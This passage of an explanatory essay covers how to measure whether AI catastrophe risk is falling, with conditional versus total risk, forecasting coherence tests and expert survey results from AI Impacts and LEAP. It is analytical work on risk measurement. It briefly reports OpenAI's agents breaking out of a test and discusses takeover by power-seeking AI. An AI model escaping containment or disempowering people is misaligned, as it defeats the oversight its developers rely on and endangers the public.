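The first total is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%, and the second is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 7% = 4.6%. Safety has improved, since the risk in the more dangerous future fell from 10% to 7% and the risk in the other stayed at 1%. Total risk still rose because the more dangerous future became twice as likely.

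Making the changes one at a time shows how much each contributed. Doubling the probability of rapid progress while leaving the risks alone raises the total from 3.7% to 6.4%, or 2.7 points. Cutting the risk in the rapid future to 7% then lowers the total by 1.8 points. If the safety improvement comes first, it lowers the total by only 0.9 points, and the higher probability of rapid progress then adds 1.8. The order matters because a protection against rapid progress lowers the total more when rapid progress is more likely. Neither order is right or wrong, so averaging them is a fair compromise. On average, the higher probability of rapid progress added 2.25 points and better safety removed 1.35, for a net rise of 0.9.

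The forecaster can also calculate how much safety would have had to improve to hold the total at 3.7%. With a 60% chance of rapid progress, the risk in the rapid future would have had to fall to 5.5%, a cut of 4.5 points instead of three.

The capability half of this example has a close parallel in late 2026. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Sceptics objected that Anthropic had redacted much of the data, and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. The blogger Zvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people nevertheless reconsidered how soon they expected the major milestones. He put the chance of an AI that fully automates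 AI research in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. Someone who raises their probability of rapid progress from 30% to 60% after reading such a report should also raise their estimate of total risk, even if their opinion of the available safety methods hasn't changed.

### Which number answers which question

The capability-conditional figure is the right measure of whether safety is gaining, because it shows how protective work has changed the danger at a given level of AI. Only total risk shows whether people are safer. The forecaster in the example should conclude that safety is gaining but people are not safer.

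Safety can improve without gaining on capabilities. In the example, safety improvements lowered risk by 1.35 points while higher capability added 2.25, so overall risk still rose. A fall in conditional risk is therefore good evidence that protective work is helping, but it doesn't show that the work is helping enough to offset the risk added by higher capability.

Total risk has a different weakness as a measure of safety work. If governments agreed to a pause that made rapid progress impossible, total risk in the example would drop from 4.6% to 1%, although nobody had made advanced AI any less dangerous. People would be safer while the pause lasted, but if it broke down and rapid progress followed, they would face the same 7% risk as before.

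So both figures are necessary, and the conditional one takes some care to state. The level of capability has to be the same each time. "Rapid progress" is a loose label, and if forecasters picture a more powerful AI in the second survey than in the first, the 10% and the 7% no longer describe the same future. A concrete condition works better, such as AI that can do the whole job of an AI researcher by 2030. (At least one survey of experts already asks for risk under slow and rapid progress separately.)

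The question also has to specify when the AI arrives. McAleese's 50% guess was for how dangerous superintelligence would be if somebody built it immediately, in 2022. If the risk fell by one percentage point a year, as he guessed, the answer would be about 46% in 2026. Asking this question every year tracks how well prepared people are at the time. The answer to "How dangerous will superintelligence be when it arrives?" already allows for the safety work that people expect to happen first, so it would stay the same even if researchers made all the progress that everyone expected.

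A third condition is how people behave. Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes they will do better, though he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies. The coin flip is therefore not his forecast, and a takeover need not mean extinction. If he gave a lower figure next year for the same reckless scenario, that would suggest the technical problem had become easier, whereas a lower overall forecast might only mean that he expected governments to be more careful.

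### Risks of waiting and risks of passing through

The hazard rate suits some dangers better than others. As McAleese explains, Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk lasts as long as some condition lasts. Humanity faces a risk from asteroids each year that it can't deflect them, and a risk of nuclear war each year that countries keep nuclear weapons, so the total risk grows with time. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from a change, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and is concentrated in the short period around it. Afterwards, either the catastrophe has happened or that danger is over, however long people waited for the change.

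For a state risk, a falling hazard rate means what it appears to mean. For a step risk, the hazard in any year is the product of two other numbers:

hazard = chance that the transition happens this year × chance of catastrophe in passing through it

Suppose the transition to superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 2% chance of happening this year. The hazard rate, meaning the chance of catastrophe this year, is 0.2%. A few years later, researchers have halved the danger of the transition to 5%, but the chance that it happens within the year has risen to 20%. The hazard rate is now 1%, five times higher. Someone watching only the hazard rate would wrongly conclude that safety had become much worse.

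The distinction underlies McAleese's argument about delay, since waiting can make the transition safer but prolongs every state risk that a well-behaved superintelligence could have ended. He puts total natural existential risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, so a year's delay would add about 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk while removing about one point of AI risk. Waiting would clearly be safer if natural risks were the only others, but on his figures it stops reducing total risk once the other risks together add more than about one point a year. Bostrom thought the state risks of waiting were low compared with the step risk from AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of his book, this was a big reason he considered fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable.

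AI may be a state risk as well as a step risk. Humanity survived the transition to having nuclear weapons, but the weapons and their danger remained. In the delayed extinctions that Growiec and Prettner describe, people likewise survive a first step but then face a lasting hazard. Lasting access to AI that can help design a virus would also be a state risk, because somebody could misuse it in any year. A forecaster who assigns all the danger to the moment AI arrives will underestimate such risks.

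### Hazards that rise and then fall

Even if safety eventually outpaces capabilities, the hazard rate may rise for decades first. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) models an economy in which existential risk rises and then falls. In the model, people develop technology powerful enough to destroy them before they are rich enough to spend heavily on protection, and the years in between are a "time of perils".

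Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, explain how the curve could turn. A planner decides what share x of the economy's potential consumption people get to enjoy. Society gives up the rest for safety, for instance by paying for pandemic detection or banning a risky process. The hazard rate is then

h = c × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology and c is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent α is how strongly better technology raises the hazard, and β is how strongly restraint lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take β to be larger than α, so that society could always reduce the hazard by holding consumption steady and putting all its growth into safety.

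At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety. People are poor, so extra goods are worth a lot to them, and the future they might lose is worth comparatively little. The hazard rises with technology. Later, when people are richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up more and more consumption for safety. If extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people get richer, the hazard falls towards zero fast enough for humanity to have some chance of surviving indefinitely. Otherwise catastrophe is certain sooner or later.

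In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today, a value chosen to match a well-known figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. It grows by 2% a year and starts to fall about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is roughly 65%. They picked the turning point partly to make the graph clear, so it isn't a forecast. But the simulation does show that the hazard rate and the ten-year risk can get worse while the chance of surviving indefinitely improves. Suppose technology leaps forward ten years overnight. The hazard jumps by 22%, and the risk over the next ten years rises from about 1.1% to 1.3%. Yet the chance of surviving indefinitely goes up by about 0.7 points, because humanity reaches the safe years without living through ten of the dangerous ones.

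This result holds only if every technology that affects the hazard speeds up together, and differential progress is about cases where they don't. In those cases, even a hazard rate that falls every year doesn't guarantee that safety is gaining fast enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective tools and policies improve on a fixed schedule while the dangerous technology accelerates. In one version, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/√(1+t), where t is time. After 99 periods it is a tenth of its starting value, and it never stops falling. Catastrophe is still certain, because the rate falls so slowly that its sum over time grows without limit. If the dangerous technology had grown more slowly, the same protective work would have left a real chance of surviving indefinitely.

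The case for speed also depends on the danger being a state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss an alternative in which developing each new technology is like a round of Russian roulette. If each round is equally dangerous whenever people play it, going faster changes only the date of the catastrophe, while stopping avoids the remaining rounds. Developing superintelligence looks more like this, and rushing may well make it more dangerous. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) reply to models in which standing still is perfectly safe. They find that where some risky technology already exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This finding is about technology as a whole, so it doesn't settle how fast companies should develop one particularly dangerous kind. In the 2024 model,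 the hazard starts to fall because a single planner pays for safety on everyone's behalf, and competing AI companies have no such planner.

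## What a change in the estimate does and does not show

An estimate of AI risk can fall for two reasons. The danger may have shrunk because a government passed a good law or developers adopted a better training method. Or the person estimating may have learned something that was true all along, as physicists did when they worked out that an atomic bomb couldn't ignite the atmosphere.

In mid-2025, Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much access to language models improves people's biology laboratory skills. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters who saw the results slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The trial didn't make anyone safer, because it only measured how much help the models of the time already gave.

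Anyone judging safety by estimated risk wants to know about changes in the danger, but a published estimate mixes them with changes in knowledge.

### What a coherent forecaster can expect

Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% today but expects to say 20% next year, after seeing next year's AI systems. They already believe the evidence will justify 20%, so they should say 20% now. In general, a coherent forecaster's present estimate equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is:

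estimate now = Σ P(evidence) × estimate after that evidence

Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale, and the rule is known as the martingale property.

Carlsmith gives an example in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, a 2023 essay written when GPT-6 was still hypothetical. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be alarmingly capable, and would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%.

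People can easily get this wrong by failing to imagine how they will react. Carlsmith describes someone who says in advance that an alarmingly capable GPT-6 would put the risk at 20%, but who would say 50% on meeting it. In advance, this person would happily agree to sell a ticket paying $100 in the event of catastrophe for $30 if GPT-6 turned out that way, since they expect the ticket to be worth $20. When the time comes they think it is worth $50 and have to sell it for $30. (The example ignores the difficulty of collecting on such a bet.)

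The same reasoning can show when published estimates are hard to reconcile. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. If one person gave both answers and meant the 0.3% as an overall forecast, they could give those capabilities at most a 20% chance, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already contributes 0.3%. If the 0.3% instead described the risk without those capabilities, the estimates don't conflict, but the 0.3% isn't a forecast of the total risk.

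The martingale property applies only when the event being estimated stays the same. It applies to total risk by 2100, but not to the risk over a moving ten-year window or the risk from superintelligence if somebody built it today. A coherent forecaster who expects safety research to succeed can expect the estimated risk from superintelligence built today to fall.

### Why falls can be common and mean little

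The average of the possible future estimates has to match the present one, but the direction of the next change can still be predictable. Carlsmith gives the example of someone about to open the newspaper who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election. Their estimate has a 99% chance of rising by one point and a 1% chance of dropping by 99.

The estimated risk of an unlikely catastrophe is often more likely to fall than to rise. Suppose a forecaster who puts the risk at 10% is waiting for the results of a major study of whether advanced models deceive their developers. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the results will lower her estimate to 5% and a 20% chance that they will raise it to 30%. Her expected estimate after the study is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, which matches her current one, so she is coherent. Yet her estimate is four times as likely to fall as to rise, even though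 the study doesn't change how dangerous the models are.

Surveying more people doesn't solve this. If a thousand forecasters with the same expectations read the same study, there would be an 80% chance that all their estimates would halve at once. This would look like overwhelming agreement that AI had become safer.

When the estimated risk is low, a doubling is usually stronger evidence than a halving that the forecaster has encountered something unexpected. Carlsmith points out that a coherent forecaster can never think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Otherwise the average of their future estimates would exceed the present one. Halving has no comparable limit. A forecaster at 10% could be almost 95% sure of dropping to 5%, if the remaining 5% or so was the chance of learning that catastrophe was certain.

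Some rises are predictable too. In an example Carlsmith takes from the researcher Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the people on board, so their risk of dying starts at 8%. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign, which would raise the risk to 10%. They should therefore expect to become slightly more worried, even though they will probably survive.

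A person who thinks that advanced AI will probably arrive soon and will probably be safe is in much the same position. Their estimate of the risk should rise slowly as advanced AI approaches. But if the estimate jumps from 8% to 50% when the sign fails to appear, the missing sign can't explain the jump.

### Carlsmith's revision of his own estimate

Carlsmith wrote the essay partly because he had made this kind of mistake himself. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, April 2021), he estimated a roughly 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 in which AI systems that people have lost control of permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. He called the estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he added a note saying it had risen to more than 10%.

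Faster AI progress can't account for the whole increase. He had given a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by 2070, so his overall estimate of 5% implied a risk of about 7.7% if such systems were built. Becoming certain that they would be built by then would have raised the overall estimate only to that 7.7%. To go above 10%, he had to think the systems would be more dangerous than he had first estimated.

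Carlsmith says he realised fairly soon after publishing that 5% was too low. It implied that he would feel about 92% sure of humanity's safety when faced with machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, and he didn't expect to feel nearly that sure. He allows that worrying evidence may have justified some of the increase, but he is content to say that he was simply wrong. A plot of his two figures would show the risk doubling in 13 months, though much of the change may have come from him correcting his first estimate.

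He also warns against keeping an old number just to be consistent. If someone said 0.1% last year without much thought and now thinks 10% is right, they should say 10%. This is good advice for being accurate, but it makes a series of estimates harder to interpret, because each correction looks like a change in the danger.

### A test for too much movement

Carlsmith reports that his worry varies from day to day. Sometimes he can't see how things could go well, and at other times the argument for catastrophe seems to depend on too many specific assumptions. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which part they are thinking about.

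A coherent forecaster can change their mind often, but not indefinitely. One of the essay's readers calculated that somebody at 20% should give less than a 0.5% chance to moving up to 30% and back down again ten times in a row. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this idea into a general test. It uses two quantities:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in an estimate. A change from 10% to 30% counts as 0.2², or 0.04.
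- Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current estimate. It is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero when the forecaster is certain.

For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof takes two lines. Write p′ for the next estimate and E for the average over everything it might be:

expected movement = E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p²

expected fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)] = E[p′²] − p²

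Both lines use the martingale property, E[p′] = p. No uncertainty remains once the question resolves, so the total expected movement equals the initial uncertainty, p(1 − p). For someone who starts at 10%, that is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

The rule also works for questions that are still open, which matters because we may not know for decades whether a catastrophe will happen. The forecaster waiting for the deception study has an expected movement of 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.01. Her uncertainty is 0.09 before the study and is expected to be 0.08 after it, so the expected reduction is also 0.01.

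Suppose another forecaster's estimate switches between 5% and 15% each year with her mood. Each switch adds 0.01 to her movement, so after nine years it totals 0.09, though she is no closer to knowing the outcome. A coherent forecaster who starts at 10% would expect the same total movement by the time she learns the outcome.

Too much movement suggests that people overreact to new evidence or forget what they knew before. Too little suggests that they underreact or cling to their first impression. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most AI news is weak evidence about whether humanity will survive the century. If the finding applies to estimates of AI risk, ordinary headlines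 will move them too much, and a decisive discovery will move them too little.

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' estimates moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. This seems to have been a personal habit, since people who revised their estimates too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much during sports matches, and about 1% too much once Augenblick and Rabin had removed the smallest trades.

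The test works far less well on estimates of AI catastrophe. It needs the same people to answer the same question repeatedly, and Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. Questions that start at 10% produce an average movement of 0.09 each, so reaching 3 would take more than thirty of them, all followed until they resolved. AI catastrophe is a single question, and asking a thousand people about it doesn't provide a thousand independent tests, because they all react to the same events. One person's series of estimates can fail the test by itself, but a series that starts at 10% has to accumulate movement of 1.64 before the test can reject coherence with 95% confidence, which would take 164 changes of ten percentage points each.

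Careless reporting also looks like excess movement. If a person's stated estimates vary randomly around what they believe, each new survey adds twice the variance of that noise to the measured movement. Noise with a standard deviation of three percentage points would add 0.0018 per survey. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to the beliefs of AI models, notes that the noise largely cancels out of the measured fall in uncertainty, so it inflates only the movement side of the comparison. Researchers could estimate the noise by asking people the same question twice in a week with no important news.

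Passing the test doesn't make an estimate accurate. Someone who answers 10% every year without looking at any evidence passes, because their estimate never moves and their uncertainty never falls. Failing the test shows that some of the movement in a series of estimates was unjustified, but not how much of the rest came from changes in the danger and how much from changes in knowledge.

### Estimating last year's risk again

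A simple way to separate them is to ask people on the same day what the risk is now and what they think, knowing what they know today, it was a year ago. Suppose a forecaster said 10% last year and says 8% this year. Asked again about last year, she says the risk was more like 6%.

| Part of the change | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in her published estimate | 8% − 10% | down 2 points |
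| What she learned about last year's danger | 6% − 10% | down 4 points |
| Change in the danger since then | 8% − 6% | up 2 points |

Her published estimates fell, although she believes the world became more dangerous. Comparing two answers given on the same day also removes some errors. If she has changed her method since last year, she will use the new one for both answers. When a survey asks for both answers at once, the same people give them, so the comparison isn't affected by different people answering in different years.

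Published studies that do this are hard to find, if any exist. The closest may be *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 forum post whose author had put the probability of AI "doom" at 3.38% a year earlier. The post notes that people use the word for both extinction and broader disasters. The author estimates the risk directly by considering eleven claims that would each rule out doom if true, then adjusts the result for what other people think. The direct estimate rose from 37.5% to 42.22%, but the adjustment changed much more. A year earlier, the author had cut the direct estimate by more than a factor of ten. The new version gives 60% weight to superforecasters, whose median was 0.88%, and 40% to the direct estimate.

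Applying the new adjustment to the old direct estimate gives 0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 37.5%, or about 15.5%. So roughly 12 of the 14 points came from a change of method, and fewer than two came from the author's revised view of the eleven claims. The author says much the same, and deserves credit for publishing enough detail to check it. But the author doesn't say how much of the smaller part came from the world becoming more dangerous and how much came from being better informed.

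It also shows why separating what people learned from what changed in the world would be difficult. The author had become more hopeful that people would stop a rogue AI in time, partly because recent incidents suggested that dangers would emerge gradually, and partly because companies and officials had responded to them. If dangers emerge gradually, that was already true last year, so this is something the author learned. The response looks like a change in the world, but it may also have revealed an existing willingness to act. A survey would need to tell people how to treat such cases. One reasonable rule is to count anything already settled a year ago, such as how existing training methods work, as knowledge, and to count new laws, systems and discoveries as changes in the world.

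Hindsight is also a problem. People who know that a year passed without disaster may decide that it was never very dangerous, or may repeat their earlier answer, if they remember it, to look consistent. The re-estimated figure is still an opinion, so the method isolates what people believe has changed, and they can be wrong.

Re-estimating total risk also misses any progress that people had already expected. A survey could capture that progress by asking how dangerous superintelligence would be if somebody built it today, and how dangerous it would have been if somebody had built it a year ago.

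### Planning to lower the risk

People can rationally plan to reduce a risk even though, by the martingale property, they can't coherently expect their estimate of it to fall. They can estimate the risk separately for each action they might take, and choose the action with the lowest estimate. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study, did some of this by also collecting estimates of how the risk in 2028 would change under various mitigation scenarios.

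Governments are more likely to impose strict rules after an alarming incident, so a forecaster asked to estimate the risk under strict rules may imagine a more dangerous world and give a higher figure. The question should instead ask how much the rules would change the risk in otherwise similar circumstances.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of catastrophe is 4% if governments adopt a security standard for AI developers and 12% if they don't, and that there is a 75% chance they will. Her overall estimate is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 12%, or 6%. If governments adopt the standard, her estimate falls by only two points, to 4%, although the standard has made the risk eight points lower than it would otherwise have been. If she had been certain from the start that they would adopt it, her estimate would have stayed at 4%.

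## What repeated surveys and expert panels have found

To learn whether the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe is falling, researchers have to ask similar people the same question in different years. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Their median estimate of the risk doubled between the last two rounds. A newer panel of experts and superforecasters answers more precise questions about catastrophe, but its most useful figures come from one survey in mid-2026.

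### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveys people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. For the fourth round, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six of these venues in 2023. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. These details come from Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian news site that covered the results when they came out. AI Impacts' own announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, also lists the sizes of the earlier rounds.

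According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all its questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. In one, respondents estimate when there will be a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Round | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence |
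|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

(A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), gives 2060 for the 2022 round, which makes no difference to the pattern.)

The expected date was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024, a drop of 27 years. Eight of those years are the time that passed between the two forecasts. The other 19 came from researchers forecasting an earlier date, and most of that change happened between 2022 and 2023.

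AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same milestone as high-level machine intelligence. The forecast date for this moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The 2024 date is 56 years after the one for high-level machine intelligence, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why the gap is so large. Still, the answers to both questions show that researchers came to expect faster progress, which is a good reason to follow each question separately over time.

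### Whether the estimated risk fell

The most direct question about risk is what probability researchers put on "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Among 1,321 respondents in 2023, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question with a different audience. In 2024 the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio.

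Over the 14 months between the two rounds, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence came five years closer and the estimated risk rose.

The median estimate doubled, while the mean rose by only about an eighth. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few people change their answers. Something like this probably happened here. In 2023, AI Impacts found that between a third and a half of participants gave 10% or more, depending on the question. In 2024, 51% did across three versions of the extinction question. If 48 out of 100 researchers say 10% or more and the rest say 5% or less, with many at exactly 5%, the median is 5%. If three of those at 5% then move to 10%, the median becomes 10%, even though the other 97 researchers give the same answers as before.

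The mean therefore gives the better idea of how much opinion shifted, and it suggests that researchers became slightly more worried. Their views on the pace of AI development are consistent with this. They remained divided over which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34% choosing faster, 34% slower and 29% the current one, but support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%.

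Whether the estimates rose depends on which 2023 question is compared with the 2024 result. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that everyone who completed the 2023 survey was asked about outcomes like extinction in two of four possible wordings. Three of the wordings produced a median of 5% and one produced 10%. Comparing that 10% with the 10% from 2024 would show no change.

The general question has no end date, which makes the rise harder to explain by faster progress alone. If the question asked only about the years before 2050, expecting AI to arrive earlier would raise the estimate by putting more of the danger inside that period. Without a deadline, expecting the same machines five years sooner should not change the total unless respondents also think five more years of work would have made the machines safer, as they may well do. They may also have learned something discouraging about existing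 methods, or the people who replied in 2024 may have been more pessimistic to begin with, since AI Impacts draws a new sample for each round.

### The delay before publication

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026. It published the previous round much faster, collecting researchers' answers in October 2023 and posting the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* on 5 January 2024.

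The researchers whose median estimate rose from 5% to 10% could not have been reacting to the summer's news. Readers could easily suppose they were, because the new figures came out in September, the same month that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of over 10%, and two months after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test. Portfolio rightly concluded that researchers had been worried for years before the headlines.

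Charting the results by publication date would also make the rise look less than half as steep as it was, because the two rounds were 14 months apart but their results came out 32 months apart.

Survey answers go out of date faster when opinion is changing, as it has been about AI progress. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI system able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Until then, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group are professional forecasters known for expecting rapid progress, and their milestone is narrower than the one the wider field expected in 2042, so their dates can't replace that estimate. But their view moved by more than a year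 within a few months, and a survey published 21 months late would miss several changes of that size.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to track opinion through monthly surveys. Its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes three years of planned surveys on what experts and the public believe about AI's future abilities, adoption and effects.

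LEAP surveys a standing panel repeatedly, whereas AI Impacts recruits new respondents for each survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The institute published the results eight weeks after the survey closed.

A stable panel is valuable because experts disagree so much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in a 2025 LEAP survey, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. When opinions differ this much, replacing a few dozen panelists could move the median even if nobody changed their mind.

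Most of the monthly surveys, or "waves", take up a new subject, such as robotics, the economy or security. The Forecasting Research Institute first repeated a question in Wave 8, in April and May 2026, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The question was how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

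| Group | Average expected level, summer 2025 | Average expected level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The same 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, so a change in who responded can't explain the change in their answers. Most changed little. About three-quarters ended within one level of where they started, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Still, the share of these experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

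This nine-month trend is real, but it is in the expected size of AI's impact, whether good or bad. A technology can reach level 10 by curing most diseases or by killing most people. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts and nearly 70% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. Expecting a positive effect doesn't imply a low estimate of catastrophic risk, though. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, nearly half of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

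Wave 8 also shows why the LEAP and AI Impacts series should not be combined. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. The superforecasters' year was 2047. LEAP's definition covers only mainly non-physical occupations and allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a human worker. AI Impacts sets a harder standard, machines that do everything better and more cheaply than humans, yet researchers had expected it to be met in 2042. A chart combining the two would show the expected arrival of powerful AI slipping by eight years between late 2024 and spring 2026, although each series on its own shows expectations rising.

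The panel has also underestimated the pace of progress. In Wave 8, experts forecast the longest software task that any AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results at 3 hours and 6 minutes. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) made a broader comparison covering 18 months of forecasts, and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. These results suggest giving more weight to the experts' answers for rapid progress than the experts themselves might, though they don't show that experts underestimate the danger of a given level of AI.

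### Wave 9 and the risk of catastrophe

In Wave 9 of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists estimated the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe under two scenarios. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

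| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are the experts' medians. The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

Converting the totals into hazard rates gives a different picture of the timing. The experts seem to have expected more danger per year before 2050 than after it, whether progress was rapid or slow. With rapid progress, the medians imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about half that afterwards. With slow progress, the yearly risk is about 0.05% between 2030 and 2050 and 0.02% after that. As with the pandemic forecasts, this calculation is rough because it treats the medians as one person's answers.

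In their written reasons, optimistic and pessimistic panelists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into imposing protective rules first.

The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute then divided each person's AI estimate by their estimate for all causes. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the dangers that don't involve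 AI were substantial on their own.

Panelists considered much smaller disasters likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public 35%. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters thought there was an even chance of it coming by 2035 and a one-in-four chance by 2031. For the experts, that works out at about 31% by 2035 and 15% by 2031. They most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems, then transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

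The rest of the wave covered developments that might make the world more fragile or better protected:

- **Cybercrime.** Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case.
- **Democracy.** China and Russia are the two authoritarian states among the ten largest economies. With rapid progress, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three would.
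- **Regulation.** Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

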